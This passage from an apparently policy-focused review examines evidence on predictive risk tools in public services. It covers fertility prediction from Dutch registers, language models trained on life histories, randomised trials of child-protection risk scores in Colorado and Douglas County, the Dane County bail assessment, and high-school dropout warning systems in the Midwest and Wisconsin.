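| Age, sex, partner, existing children and education | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Stated intention to have a child, alone | 0.64 | Not recorded |
| Best model in the challenge | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling set by chance | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The best register model identified 64% of the new parents, and 55% of the people it flagged had a child. It scored lower than the survey model even though it was trained on data from about 4,000 times as many people. Part of the gap is an artefact of births being more common in the survey sample. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted the survey data to match the register's birth rate, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, too close to the register model's 0.59 to be clearly better. But when both models were tested on the same people, the survey model's errors were still smaller.

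Most of the survey's predictive strength came from asking people whether and when they intended to have a child. Only 38% of the survey models beat a regression that used only those answers, and two of the models performed substantially worse when the researchers retrained them without the answers. Tax and housing records do not contain this information, so linking more of them would not have supplied it.

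Training on more people improved accuracy, but the gains became marginal beyond roughly 100,000. The best register model scored 0.50 when trained on a sample the size of the survey and 0.59 when trained on the full four million. If a similar pattern holds for child protection records, which nobody has established, a county as large as Allegheny already has most of the accuracy that extra cases could bring.

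The case for more facts is stronger here than in the Fragile Families data. The best register model scored three times as high as the model using five basic facts, but some of that gap comes from the scoring. The basic model flagged only people with at least a 50% chance of a birth, which few people reach when the base rate is 15%, while several teams chose the cut-off that gave them the best F1. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people who appeared in both datasets, which is fairer evidence that linking the data can help.

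The ceiling in the table comes from a simulation in which the only obstacles to perfect prediction were chance in conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. The best models fall well short of it, so better information could still improve them. Records of medical treatment and prescriptions might have helped, but the organisers had excluded them as too sensitive. Better methods seem less likely to help, judging by those the teams tried. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of new parents, and combining models did not improve predictions. A version of life2vec scored 0.57, slightly below an established method based on decision trees.

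### What language models add

A language model fine-tuned on written summaries of Dutch people's lives also scored 0.57. In *The Book of Life approach*, Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) explain that such summaries can easily record events that are awkward to fit into a table with one row of numbers per person, such as James leaving his parents' home in Amsterdam, spending six months in Leeuwarden and coming back to live with Lisa. They wrote over 100 million of these "books of life", about three pages each, for four million people. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) uses a similar method to predict people's moves between homes.

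Language models have improved a lot since the Dutch result in 2024. A stronger model might find patterns in the registers that earlier models missed, but it would still not find intentions that nobody recorded.

Some newer results are better. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter language model on the histories of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey. Given a person's history up to some point, the model predicted the next recorded event, such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%.

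The second gain is large and required no extra records about the people in the survey. The language model had already learned from its general training how apprenticeships, certificates and careers fit together, so it needed data on fewer people. For an agency with limited records, that may be a cheaper way to improve predictions than building a data warehouse. But the task includes some easy cases, such as the end of military service, which almost always follows its start. A hotline screener also needs to know whether one particular event will happen to a child at all, which is a different problem from predicting the next event in a list.

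*Large language models predict cognition and education* reports another favourable result. Its models used essays by members of a British cohort born in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment could. Like the answers to the Dutch question about having children, the essays came from the people themselves. This fits Okidegbe's complaint that official records leave out most of what people know about their own lives. But it also raises a problem for her side, because the remedy would have the state collect people's own words in order to score them.

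### Case notes

Child protection agencies already hold a great deal of text in caseworkers' notes on visits, phone calls and meetings. Most risk models ignore these notes, which might contain context that coded fields lose.

In an early test, What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, worked with four English councils to build models that predicted outcomes such as whether a child's case would become more serious. It published the results in 2020 as *Machine Learning in Children's Services: Does It Work?* None of the models reached the standard the centre had set in advance. On average, they missed four in five of the children who went on to have the outcome, and six in ten of the children they flagged did not have it. Adding text from reports and assessments did not improve the predictions. The councils had far fewer cases than a national register, and the methods for reading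 text were much weaker than today's, so the results are weaker evidence about what is possible now.

Later researchers mostly used the notes for other purposes. Saxena and colleagues studied how workers write about risk using topic modelling, which groups words that tend to appear together. According to *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), that research suggested how procedures and temporary circumstances influence decisions, which a list of past referrals would not show. Other researchers examined whether language tools could worsen racial bias. An earlier study by Moon's group found limits to predicting outcomes from case notes.

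If a worker writes in her notes that she has started looking for a foster home, the note will predict removal extremely well, but only because she has already decided on it. A model trained on such notes would score highly on past cases but give a screener nothing useful at the first phone call.

Moon and colleagues tried a more modest use at a large Canadian agency that worried it was keeping some families' cases open too long. They used a language model, run on local computers to protect privacy, to search for notes that recorded progress towards the goals in each family's service plan. The model could identify progress and departures from the plan, but it failed on cases that called for a social worker's judgement, where staff most wanted help. Even so, a tool that helps a worker notice that a family has met its goals can benefit that family fairly directly, without forecasting anything,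 because the worker can then close the case.

### Judges, algorithms and bail in New York

Supporters' best evidence from past records compares a model with the person who would otherwise decide. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used several hundred thousand New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. When deciding on release, New York judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers trained a model on defendants whom judges had released, using their charges, criminal record and age, and then simulated releasing people in order of predicted risk.

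"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimates that New York City could use a predictive model to cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or to jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. These gains came from how poorly judges had sorted the same cases rather than from exceptional accuracy, since the model's AUC was only about 0.71. Judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released then missed court.

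This is a serious argument for prediction but not for collecting more data, because the model used facts that were already in the court file and visible to the judges.

A jailed defendant has no chance to miss court, so nobody knows what that person would have done. The researchers therefore assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. But judges may have had good reasons for treating them differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of remorse and a gang tattoo, which a judge can see but a database usually doesn't contain. If judges jailed people for reasons like these, the model would underestimate the risk of releasing them.

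The researchers had a partial check because some judges were more lenient than others with similar cases. If one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80, the model can choose the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The lenient judge actually released the remaining 80, so the researchers know their outcomes and can compare them with those of the stricter judge's 80. The model did better in such comparisons. However, the check works only for jailing more people than the lenient judges did. The projected 41.9% reduction in the number of people jailed still depends on the assumption about people whom judges had detained. It also comes from a simulation in which judges obey the model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on decisions in real courts.

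### When helping people makes a model look worse

Every test described here compares a prediction with what happened under the services that existed at the time. Once an agency acts on the predictions, they can be less accurate where families benefit more. For example, two counties might each give the top score to 100 children, of whom the model predicts 48 will enter foster care. Only 24 might enter care in the county that offers the families childcare and drug treatment, compared with 60 in the county that puts them under closer surveillance.

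A routine accuracy check would show that the model had badly overestimated the risk in the first county. In the second, the high-scoring children would stand out from the rest even more than before, which would tend to raise the AUC. Some of the extra removals there might have protected a child and others might have broken up a family needlessly, but both kinds would affect the accuracy figures in the same way.

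## Randomised trials in child protection, courts and schools

To learn whether a score helps people, an agency has to compare cases that staff handled with the score against similar cases that they handled without it. If teams look up scores only when they feel unsure, the cases with scores will be harder, and the children in them may do worse for that reason alone. If a county gives every team the score from January, anything else that changed then will also affect a comparison with earlier cases. Randomising access avoids both problems. When chance decides which families' scores workers can see, the two groups differ on average only in that access, so a later gap in injuries or arrests comes either from access to the score or from luck.

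Workers may ignore a score they are given, so researchers usually compare the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not anyone looked at the score. This *intention-to-treat* comparison measures the effect of offering the tool, and offering it is all an agency can do if its staff remain free to disagree with the score.

### The Colorado trial

The trial in the larger Colorado county ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Grimon and Mills analysed 4,681 children who appeared in 2,832 referrals. They randomised mothers, so a child who was reported again stayed in the same group. Meetings followed the same routine for both groups, except that the screen showed no score for control families. When a score was available, teams wrote it down at least 73% of the time, although they did not have to consult it.

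To measure harm, Grimon and Mills linked the children to hospital records from the whole state. This goes some way towards meeting the objection that researchers judge these tools by the agency's own behaviour, because a hospital will treat a broken arm whatever the agency decided. They counted six kinds of visit:

- high-priority admissions;
- injuries;
- emergency visits that routine care might have prevented, such as some asthma attacks;
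- exposure to drugs or other substances;
- assault or self-harm;
- visits that a doctor coded as maltreatment.

They put each count on a common scale and averaged the six into a harm index. They ignored the first 30 days after a referral because an investigator who sends a child to a doctor would otherwise seem to have caused harm.

Children whose teams could see the score had a harm index 0.05 standard deviations lower than the control group's (p = 0.046). That difference is about a ninth of the gap between children who entered foster care during the trial and the others, whose index was 0.46 standard deviations lower. Children whose teams could see the score also had 21% fewer injury admissions, or about 3.4 fewer per hundred children (p = 0.068).

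Teams investigated about 30% of referrals with or without the score, so investigating more families does not explain this improvement. Families don't seem to have avoided hospitals either, because the total number of visits hardly changed. In about 11% of the treatment group, workers tried to look up a score but could not get one. Those children did no better than the control group, as one would expect if the score itself mattered.

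The score also had no detectable effect on how many children were reported again or entered foster care, which are the outcomes developers usually train such models to predict. If Grimon and Mills had relied only on these two measures, they would have concluded that the tool did nothing for children.

### How workers used the score

In Colorado, teams with the risk score investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, and so did teams in the control group, although one would expect the score to send investigators to the children with the highest scores. One reason is that state law makes the decision depend heavily on the new allegation, which the score leaves out. Another is that the county had already investigated 30% of the children with the top score within the previous year.

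Grimon and Mills conclude that workers chose better among children with similar scores. Their main test uses the children whom teams screened out. Nobody investigated these children, so what happened to them afterwards mostly reflects how much danger they were in at the time. An index of harm to these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score, which suggests that teams with the score screened out safer children. This result is only marginally significant, but evidence from the investigated children also supports the conclusion. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of them when the screening team had the score and on 6% when it did not. Investigators didn't normally see the score, so it's unlikely that they found more injuries just because they looked harder.

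These figures also imply that investigations, or the services that followed them, were quite effective for the children who newly received them. Random assignment gave both groups the same expected level of danger at the start. If the 70% of children whom teams screened out were 0.06 standard deviations safer in the score group than in the control group, the 30% whom they investigated must have been about 0.14 more at risk. Yet the score group as a whole came to less harm, so its investigated children must have ended up about as well as those in the control group, or slightly better, despite starting in more danger. Each of these estimates is uncertain, so the true effect could be much smaller, but this is rare evidence that a well-targeted investigation can protect a child's health.

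The trial can't show how much harm an unnecessary investigation does, because hospital records don't include a parent's fear or a family's humiliation and the number of investigations stayed the same.

Grimon and Mills think that a summary of old records helped workers judge new allegations by saving them effort. Workers who no longer had to piece together a long history could concentrate on what the caller had just reported. In the teams' notes, references to siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63% of cases, and words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose from 65% to 69%. The reduction in harm was concentrated in the half of cases whose notes contained some sign of uncertainty, with no measurable effect in the other half.

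Counting words is a rough measure of what people were thinking. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number at all would have reminded workers to take the family's past seriously. According to the AEA RCT Registry (2022), where economists publish their plans for trials, some teams were to get an explanation of the risk factors without the score. This might have helped settle the question, but it never took place because the partner organisation asked to drop it for practical reasons.

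The results give little support to requiring workers to follow the score. Among control children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, so a rule requiring an investigation might have caught children whom the teams missed. When teams could see the score, the figure was only 0.1. These teams had apparently found most of the endangered children without such a rule, which would mainly have added investigations of other children.

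Grimon and Mills also simulated leaving the whole decision to the algorithm. Children would have done no better than they did when workers decided with the score, even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Using the algorithm alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children.

### How firm the Colorado result is

The injury estimate has shrunk from 32% in Grimon and Mills's abstract for the American Economic Association session *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024) to 29% in the 2025 version of their paper and 21% now. The 29% figure covered 3,431 children. The current one covers all 4,681, including some who joined near the end and had little time in which a hospital visit could occur. Including them probably dilutes any real effect, but it also avoids an exclusion that Grimon and Mills had not registered in advance.

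The conference abstract also reported that workers with the tool were less likely to investigate high-risk children and more likely to investigate low-risk ones. This early finding has since disappeared, and Grimon and Mills traced it to 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings, where nobody consulted the tool. They disclose the correction, which shows how much the conclusions can depend on which few hundred children are in the sample.

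The harm index has a similar weakness. Grimon and Mills registered the types of hospital visit before they received the data, but not how they would combine them. Most of the methods they have since tried give much the same answer, but a plain count of distinct visits gives a p-value of 0.10. A result just under the usual threshold of 0.05 is less convincing when the researchers could have chosen another measure that put it above. The original plan also listed dozens of other outcomes, including truancy and test scores, but the researchers could not get the school records.

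The most dramatic result is that access to the score reduced by about 60% a child's chance of being among the 1% with the highest harm index. But this group contains only about 47 children, and the researchers did not register this outcome either.

There were also mistakes in the randomisation. The software overwrote some families' assignments, so the researchers left out 238 children. An attempted repair moved 80 children from the control group to the treatment group and made large sibling groups with no listed mother more likely to get the score. Grimon and Mills adjust for family size. Under their most pessimistic assumption about the children who switched groups, the reduction in the harm index is 0.041 (p = 0.10).

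The findings on race are the least secure. Among children in the control group with below-median scores, Black children were 43 percentage points more likely than others to face an investigation. With the tool, the gap almost vanished. This would be remarkable if it held up, because critics expect a model trained on past removals to widen racial gaps. But only 170 children in the sample (3.6%) were Black, and some of the groups compared had only about two dozen members. When Grimon and Mills used their registered method, which treats the score as a number from 1 to 20 instead of splitting it at the median, they could no longer distinguish the change from zero. The same is true of their estimates that the tool narrowed gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income.

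The trial is encouraging but not conclusive. The mechanism is coherent, and several separate measures fit it. But the main estimate is of borderline statistical significance, and it comes from one county whose population is 92% white.

The tool's low price is a stronger reason to try it elsewhere. It cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that. Grimon and Mills estimate that it kept about 20 children out of the worst-harmed 1%. If each of them would otherwise have cost public services $62,500, a low estimate for a maltreated child, the saving is $1.25 million. The saving could be smaller, because many of these children may already have been maltreated and the estimate of 20 is uncertain, but a quarter of it would still cover the first two years. A county could reasonably adopt a cheap tool on evidence like this, especially if it randomised access at first to add to the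 evidence.

### Douglas County

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman tested a closely related tool in Douglas County. Their trial began in February 2019, and the county planned to run it for a year, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The researchers randomised teams instead of families. On a given day, some teams had the score and others did not, so a family in the control group could move into the treatment group the next time someone reported it. This design works well for studying a single decision but is less suited to tracking children over time, because the two groups gradually become more alike.

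The score had only small effects on decisions. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report that workers who had the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. They suggest that workers worried more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family without good reason.

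Recordings of the meetings help explain why so little changed. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, in which teams discussed 207 reports for about 12 minutes each. Teams in the treatment group were supposed to reach an initial view before looking up the score. If the score matched their view, they moved on. They mostly ignored mid-range scores, which one worker called "useless". A score of 12, for example, gave them no clear direction on whether to investigate.

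When a score conflicted with the team's judgment, workers usually looked for reasons it was wrong. They screened out one child with a score of 19 because the parents' drug problems were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. In another case, they expected a low score because the model could not account for a recent divorce that might have led a parent to drink. High scores changed only two decisions. One involved a child with cuts that could have been scratches or signs of abuse. The team had decided to screen the report out, but they took the uncertainty more seriously because the score was 16.

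The workers had some reason to doubt the model, because it had no information about the new allegation. In the larger county, workers with the score also screened out many high-scoring children, and those children later came to about as much harm as the average child. The transcripts don't record what later happened to the children, so we can't tell from them whether the Douglas County teams were equally good at spotting false alarms.

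The timing of the score may matter. Teams in Douglas County saw it after forming an opinion, whereas teams in the larger county saw it before deciding. People who have made up their minds tend to look for reasons to keep their choice. But the counties also differ in size and wealth, so the comparison can't establish that timing caused the difference.

The two trials may not conflict. Fitzpatrick and her co-authors set out to study investigations, repeat reports and foster care. Grimon and Mills also found no overall change in any of these. The improvement they found was in hospital records, which the Douglas County trial did not use, so that trial could have missed a reduction in injuries.

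Neither trial shows whether the effects last. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a large western county where, because of a technical limitation, only morning meetings could display the score. The study was not a randomised trial, but it covered 2020 to 2023 and found small changes in screening decisions, mostly in the first months. Workers may pay less attention to the score once it is no longer new, or they may learn to anticipate it.

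### Bail in Dane County

In court, one person usually makes the decision, and the score often comes with a recommendation. Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. People arrested there soon appear before a judicial officer called a commissioner. The commissioner can release them on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or set cash bail, which they must pay to get out of jail.

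The assessment uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history to produce a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new crime, another for the risk of a missed hearing, and a warning flag for violence. A second set of rules, which incorporates local policy, turns these into a recommendation. In a random half of hearings, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides could see the scores, the flag and the recommendation. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) compared the two halves after a two-year follow-up.

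Commissioners did respond. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, which is high, the decisions differed as follows:

| Decision | With the assessment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

But the outcomes did not improve. In the group with the assessment, 28% of cases involved a new crime before the case ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that chance can easily explain. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant change in violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail or racial disparities. They conclude that the tool did no harm either, which is true of the outcomes they measured. However, more people with a score of 5 had to find money for bail, without any measurable reduction in crime.

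Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the assessment did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, the share who missed a hearing rose only modestly with the score. This evidence leaves out anyone who stayed in jail throughout. If commissioners kept the riskiest high-scorers in jail, the remaining high-scorers would look safer than high-scorers as a whole.

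The other explanation is that bail decisions change few people's behaviour, which is a more serious problem for the idea that prediction can repair the courts. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of people would commit a crime or miss court under one bail decision but not under a stricter one. Suppose the tool leads a commissioner to set cash bail for 13 more people out of every hundred. If one in twenty of those 13 responds to bail, the tool changes the behaviour of fewer than one person in that hundred. A tool that identified the people who respond could do more, but a risk score isn't designed to identify them.

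### Did the judge make fewer mistakes?

A tool might still help a judge sort people correctly even if bail deters hardly anyone. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, using one judge's cases from the Dane County trial. They found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There were signs that it encouraged stricter decisions for men it rated as risky and helped some women avoid needlessly harsh ones.

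In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) went on to measure the accuracy of judges' decisions. They count a decision as correct if the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have got into trouble on a signature bond, or gives a signature bond to someone who would not. Accuracy is usually hard to measure because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but random assignment provides a way round this problem.

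In an illustrative example with 100 cases in each group, a judge without the score gives 80 people signature bonds, and 20 of them get into trouble. With the score, the judge gives 78 people signature bonds, and 19 get into trouble. Because assignment was random, the two groups should contain the same number of people who would get into trouble on a signature bond. One fewer of them got a signature bond with the score, so one more must have got cash bail. Two more people got cash bail in total, so the other must have been someone who would have caused no trouble. The judge has corrected one mistake and made another, and is no more accurate overall.

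Applying this reasoning to the real cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. They also estimated that if the algorithm's recommendations had been final, it would generally have done worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw the score. The algorithm recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white people than for white people.

The Dane County trial is a useful check on the New York simulation by Kleinberg and his colleagues, in which an algorithm sorted defendants much better than judges did. Both results can be right. Kleinberg's team trained its model on a very large number of local cases, while the Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts and was not built for Dane County. A better model might have done more there. But Kleinberg's team calculated the New York gains by assuming that judges would follow the model, while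 the Dane County trial measured what happens when judges are free to ignore the assessment. Griffin and colleagues were also studying the assessment in randomised trials elsewhere, which should show whether the weak prediction and the weak effect of bail are specific to Dane County.

### Early warnings in high schools

Schools use predictions to offer help, so a mistaken warning usually does less damage than it would in a court. *Getting Students on Track for Graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial in 73 high schools in three Midwestern states, covering 37,671 pupils in their first or second year of high school. In the 2014–15 school year, 37 schools were randomly assigned to introduce the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System, and the other 36 carried on as usual.

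The system is simpler than the child protection tools. It flags pupils who cross a fixed threshold, such as missing 10% of school time or failing a course. A staff team is then supposed to work through seven steps, which include reviewing the flags, finding the underlying causes, choosing help for each pupil and checking whether it works.

After one year, two of the five main measures had improved:

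| Pupils with | Early warning schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of school time missed | 10% | 14% |
| At least one failed course | 21% | 26% |
| A grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% |
| At least one suspension | 9% | 9% |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

Only the differences in absence and course failure are statistically significant, but they are large enough to matter. In a school with a thousand pupils in these two years, about 40 fewer would be chronically absent and about 50 fewer would fail a course. Average grades were also slightly higher, at 2.98 against 2.87, when Faria and colleagues analysed the full range of grades instead of a single cut-off.

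It is hard to say how the system achieved this. Nearly all the schools using it struggled to carry out the seven steps. They were more likely than the other schools to have a team for pupils at risk, but they didn't review data more often or offer more kinds of help. Perhaps the teams gave the existing help to pupils who needed it more, much as the Colorado workers seem to have redirected their investigations.

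A less encouraging possibility is that staff responded to the measures themselves. Schools record attendance, and teachers decide who fails. A teacher who knows that the school is watching course failures might give a struggling pupil a bare pass. Hospital injuries are much harder to influence in this way. Credits towards graduation, which are closer to what the system is meant to improve, did not change, although one year may be too short to see a difference.

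The trial also cannot isolate the effect of the flags, because schools received both a data tool and a new way of working together, and either alone might have reduced absence. In Colorado, by contrast, teams followed the same routine for both groups, and only the score differed.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | What staff received | Effect on decisions | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
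| Larger Colorado county | A score based on family history, before the final decision | No more investigations, but apparently better choices | Less hospital-recorded harm; no change in repeat reports or removals |
| Douglas County | A similar score, after a first opinion | Slightly more investigations of high-risk reports | Health not measured |
| Dane County | Risk scores and a bail recommendation | Bail moved modestly towards the recommendations | No significant change |
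| Midwestern high schools | Warning flags and a team process | More teams, but no more kinds of help | Less absence and course failure; no change in credits |

How closely people followed the tool doesn't explain the pattern of results. Commissioners in Dane County moved towards the recommendations but nothing else changed, while children in Colorado seem to have been safer even though workers did not move towards the high scores. An agency that judges its tool by how often staff agree with it could therefore misjudge whether it helps.

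Differences in what each decision can do for the person may better explain why the trials' results differ. A caseworker who visits an injured child can arrange treatment, offer services or ask a court to step in. Bail of a few hundred dollars gives people a reason to behave but does nothing about an addiction or a lack of transport to court. If only about 5% of people respond to bail, Dane County would gain little even from a perfect ranking by risk.

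Staff knowledge that the tool leaves out may also matter. Colorado workers had the full allegation and knew that the score did not use it, so they could see what they had to add. The commissioner's tool already included the current charge and gave a recommendation, which leaves a busy official less to add.

Chance could also explain some of the contrast. The Colorado result is only just significant, and a repeat of the trial might well find a smaller effect or none. The two trials measured such different outcomes that nobody can say whether the effect was larger in Colorado than in Dane County. Trials that changed a single feature, such as when a team sees the score, would be more informative than further comparisons between places.

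### More data, or better use of old records

None of these trials varied the amount of data. In Colorado, workers in both groups could look up nearly everything that went into the score if they had the time, and the tool saved its users the search. The schools' flags came from attendance and marks that schools already record, and the Public Safety Assessment uses facts that courts routinely hold. Where people benefited, this was because staff made better use of existing records or because of the meetings and routines that came with the tools.

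The Colorado agency deliberately limited the data used by the model. Grimon and Mills think this helped because it reminded workers that their own diligence still mattered. They write that when people share the decision, "making more data available to the algorithm is not necessarily better". The trial did not test this interpretation, since no team had a score based on more records.

Better prediction may still help. Grimon and Mills simulated an agency with perfect foresight, which investigated exactly the children who would otherwise come to the most harm. It did better than workers who had the score, provided that an investigation prevents a great deal of harm. They suggest that richer data might capture part of this gain, though no real model comes close to perfect foresight.

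A direct test of data expansion would need three groups of families. Workers would see no score for the first group, a score based on the agency's own files for the second, and a score that also used health, benefit and jail records for the third. If a score reduces harm by 0.05 standard deviations, the extra records will probably add less than that, and detecting an effect half as big takes about four times as many children. The 4,681 children in Colorado were barely enough to detect the effect of having a score, so the test would need many thousands more, probably from several counties.

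Linked data did prove valuable in Colorado for measuring outcomes. Researchers later used hospital records, with names removed, to find out whether children were getting hurt less often. These records played no part in the score, and an agency can measure outcomes this way without showing a family's medical history to anyone who decides whether to investigate.

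## Natural experiments and before-and-after studies

Most agencies that adopt a predictive tool give it to all their staff at once. This leaves no group without the tool, so researchers who want to know its effect have to find a comparison in the records. Their results are usually less certain than those of a good trial, but their studies can cover a whole state for a decade, long enough to learn whether staff keep using a tool once it is no longer new.

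### Two ways to find a comparison group

A *cutoff comparison*, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, compares people just above and just below a threshold. Suppose a school system labels pupils high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating is below 78.5%. A pupil at 78% and a pupil at 79% are nearly alike, but only the first gets the label. If graduation rates jump at the threshold instead of changing smoothly, the label is the likely cause. The result applies only to people near the threshold, and someone with a 40% chance of graduating may respond differently. Few people are that close to the threshold, so the estimate is often imprecise. The comparison fails if staff can push scores across the threshold, or if another rule uses the same one. It also misses any effect the tool has on both sides of the threshold, such as counsellors paying more attention to everyone.

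A *before-and-after comparison with a control group*, or difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group that got the tool with the change in a similar group that didn't. Suppose removals after a hotline call fall from 10% to 7% in a county that adopts a tool, and from 10% to 9% in a similar county that doesn't. The second county's drop suggests that one of the three percentage points would have happened anyway, so the researcher attributes the other two to the tool. This assumes that without the tool both counties would have changed by the same amount, which nobody can observe. Researchers can check whether the two counties' rates moved together in earlier years, but that can't rule out a second change that reached only the adopting county at the same time, such as a new director or a new rule about home visits.

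### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 led American schools to collect far more data. Early warning systems using this data spread quickly, and by 2015 more than half of public schools had one. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) describe this history and evaluate Wisconsin's statewide Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which began in 2012. DEWS uses more than 40 facts about pupils and their schools to estimate each middle school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. The state education department posts the results online, and high school counsellors mostly use them to decide which new pupils to look at first. The department recommends starting with the high-risk group but doesn't require it.

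The system ranks pupils well. Nearly 97% of those it rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high-risk and about 90% of pupils statewide.

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the ratings helped pupils by comparing those on either side of the thresholds between risk groups, using records on more than 200,000 pupils from 2013 to 2021. Placement in a higher-risk group seemed to raise a pupil's chance of graduating on time by about 5%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −2% to 12%, so the data are consistent with anything from slight harm to a large benefit. The result was also inconclusive when they looked only at schools that regularly used the system. A 5% effect would be valuable for a tool that runs largely on records schools already keep, but after a decade of predictions it is still uncertain whether the effect exists.

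Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to help the pupils whom DEWS flagged. *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, published by the technology news site The Markup, supports this. It quotes one superintendent who recalls, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" Middle schools in Racine once used the ratings to choose pupils for a programme that included sending disruptive ones to a separate classroom. Pupils flagged there may have got something quite different from tutoring or counselling.

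The system also began as a substitute for grants to districts. In 2011 the education department asked for $20 million for Every Child a Graduate, a grant programme that would have sent resources directly to struggling districts. According to The Markup, Governor Scott Walker dropped the programme from a budget that cut state school funding by nearly $800 million, or about 7%. The department then turned to prediction and piloted DEWS the following year. Nobody knows whether the grants would have worked, but they would have paid for help that schools had to find for themselves under DEWS.

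### School data instead of pupil data

The grants would have gone to districts. Perdomo and colleagues' other main finding is that targeting by place could have worked about as well as scoring individual pupils. They compared predictions that used only facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income, with predictions that also used each pupil's test scores, absences and disciplinary record. Adding the pupil data improved accuracy only slightly. Wisconsin's districts are so divided by income and race that a pupil's school already indicates much of the risk of not graduating. Within a school, test scores, race and gender are only weakly related to graduation.

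Their argument for targeting by school has three steps:

1. A targeting method only has to find pupils who would benefit from help.
2. Help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate.
3. School and district data are good enough to find a group of such pupils.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for every effect size their estimate allows, a programme aimed at the weakest schools would raise graduation rates at least as much as one that targets students by their individual scores.

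The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is plausible for broad support such as extra counsellors. But if a programme does most for the few pupils in the deepest trouble, identifying them individually is more useful, and a school average can't do that. The third step depends on how unequal the schools are, as in the mathematical models of targeting, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their result to places as different as New York City.

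Five schools account for 10% of Wisconsin's dropouts. The state has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so if a tenth of them fail to finish on time, about 650 of those pupils a year are in these five schools. Officials can identify the schools without a 40-variable model.

This study comes closest to testing data expansion itself, and the detailed records on individuals added little. They did help with ranking, so a school that has already received extra money could still use them to decide which students a counsellor should see first.

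### What a high-risk label means

The Markup reports that DEWS is wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicts that a pupil won't graduate on time. This error rate results mostly from the threshold the state chose, rather than from a failure of the model. DEWS labels pupils high-risk when their estimated chance of graduating is below 78.5%, after allowing for a margin of error. Pupils with a 75% chance therefore get the label, even though three out of four of them will graduate if the estimate is perfect.

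A low threshold for extra help is sensible, since it costs little to offer support to a pupil who turns out not to need it. It becomes a problem when people take the high-risk label as a forecast of failure. Educators said they had received little training on how the state produced the predictions, and students called the label stigmatising and discouraging. The state's guide for schools did not mention that the predictions used race, gender and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunches.

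The Markup reported that false alarms were significantly more common for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white pupils. Perdomo and colleagues found that the predictions were more accurate for non-white pupils, but warned that the system ranks white pupils ahead of non-white pupils who are equally at risk. These findings can all be true, because the system will flag more of a group's eventual graduates when more of that group is near or below the threshold. A Black pupil who was going to graduate could therefore be more likely to get a discouraging label, while a Black pupil in difficulty could get less priority than a white classmate with the same problems.

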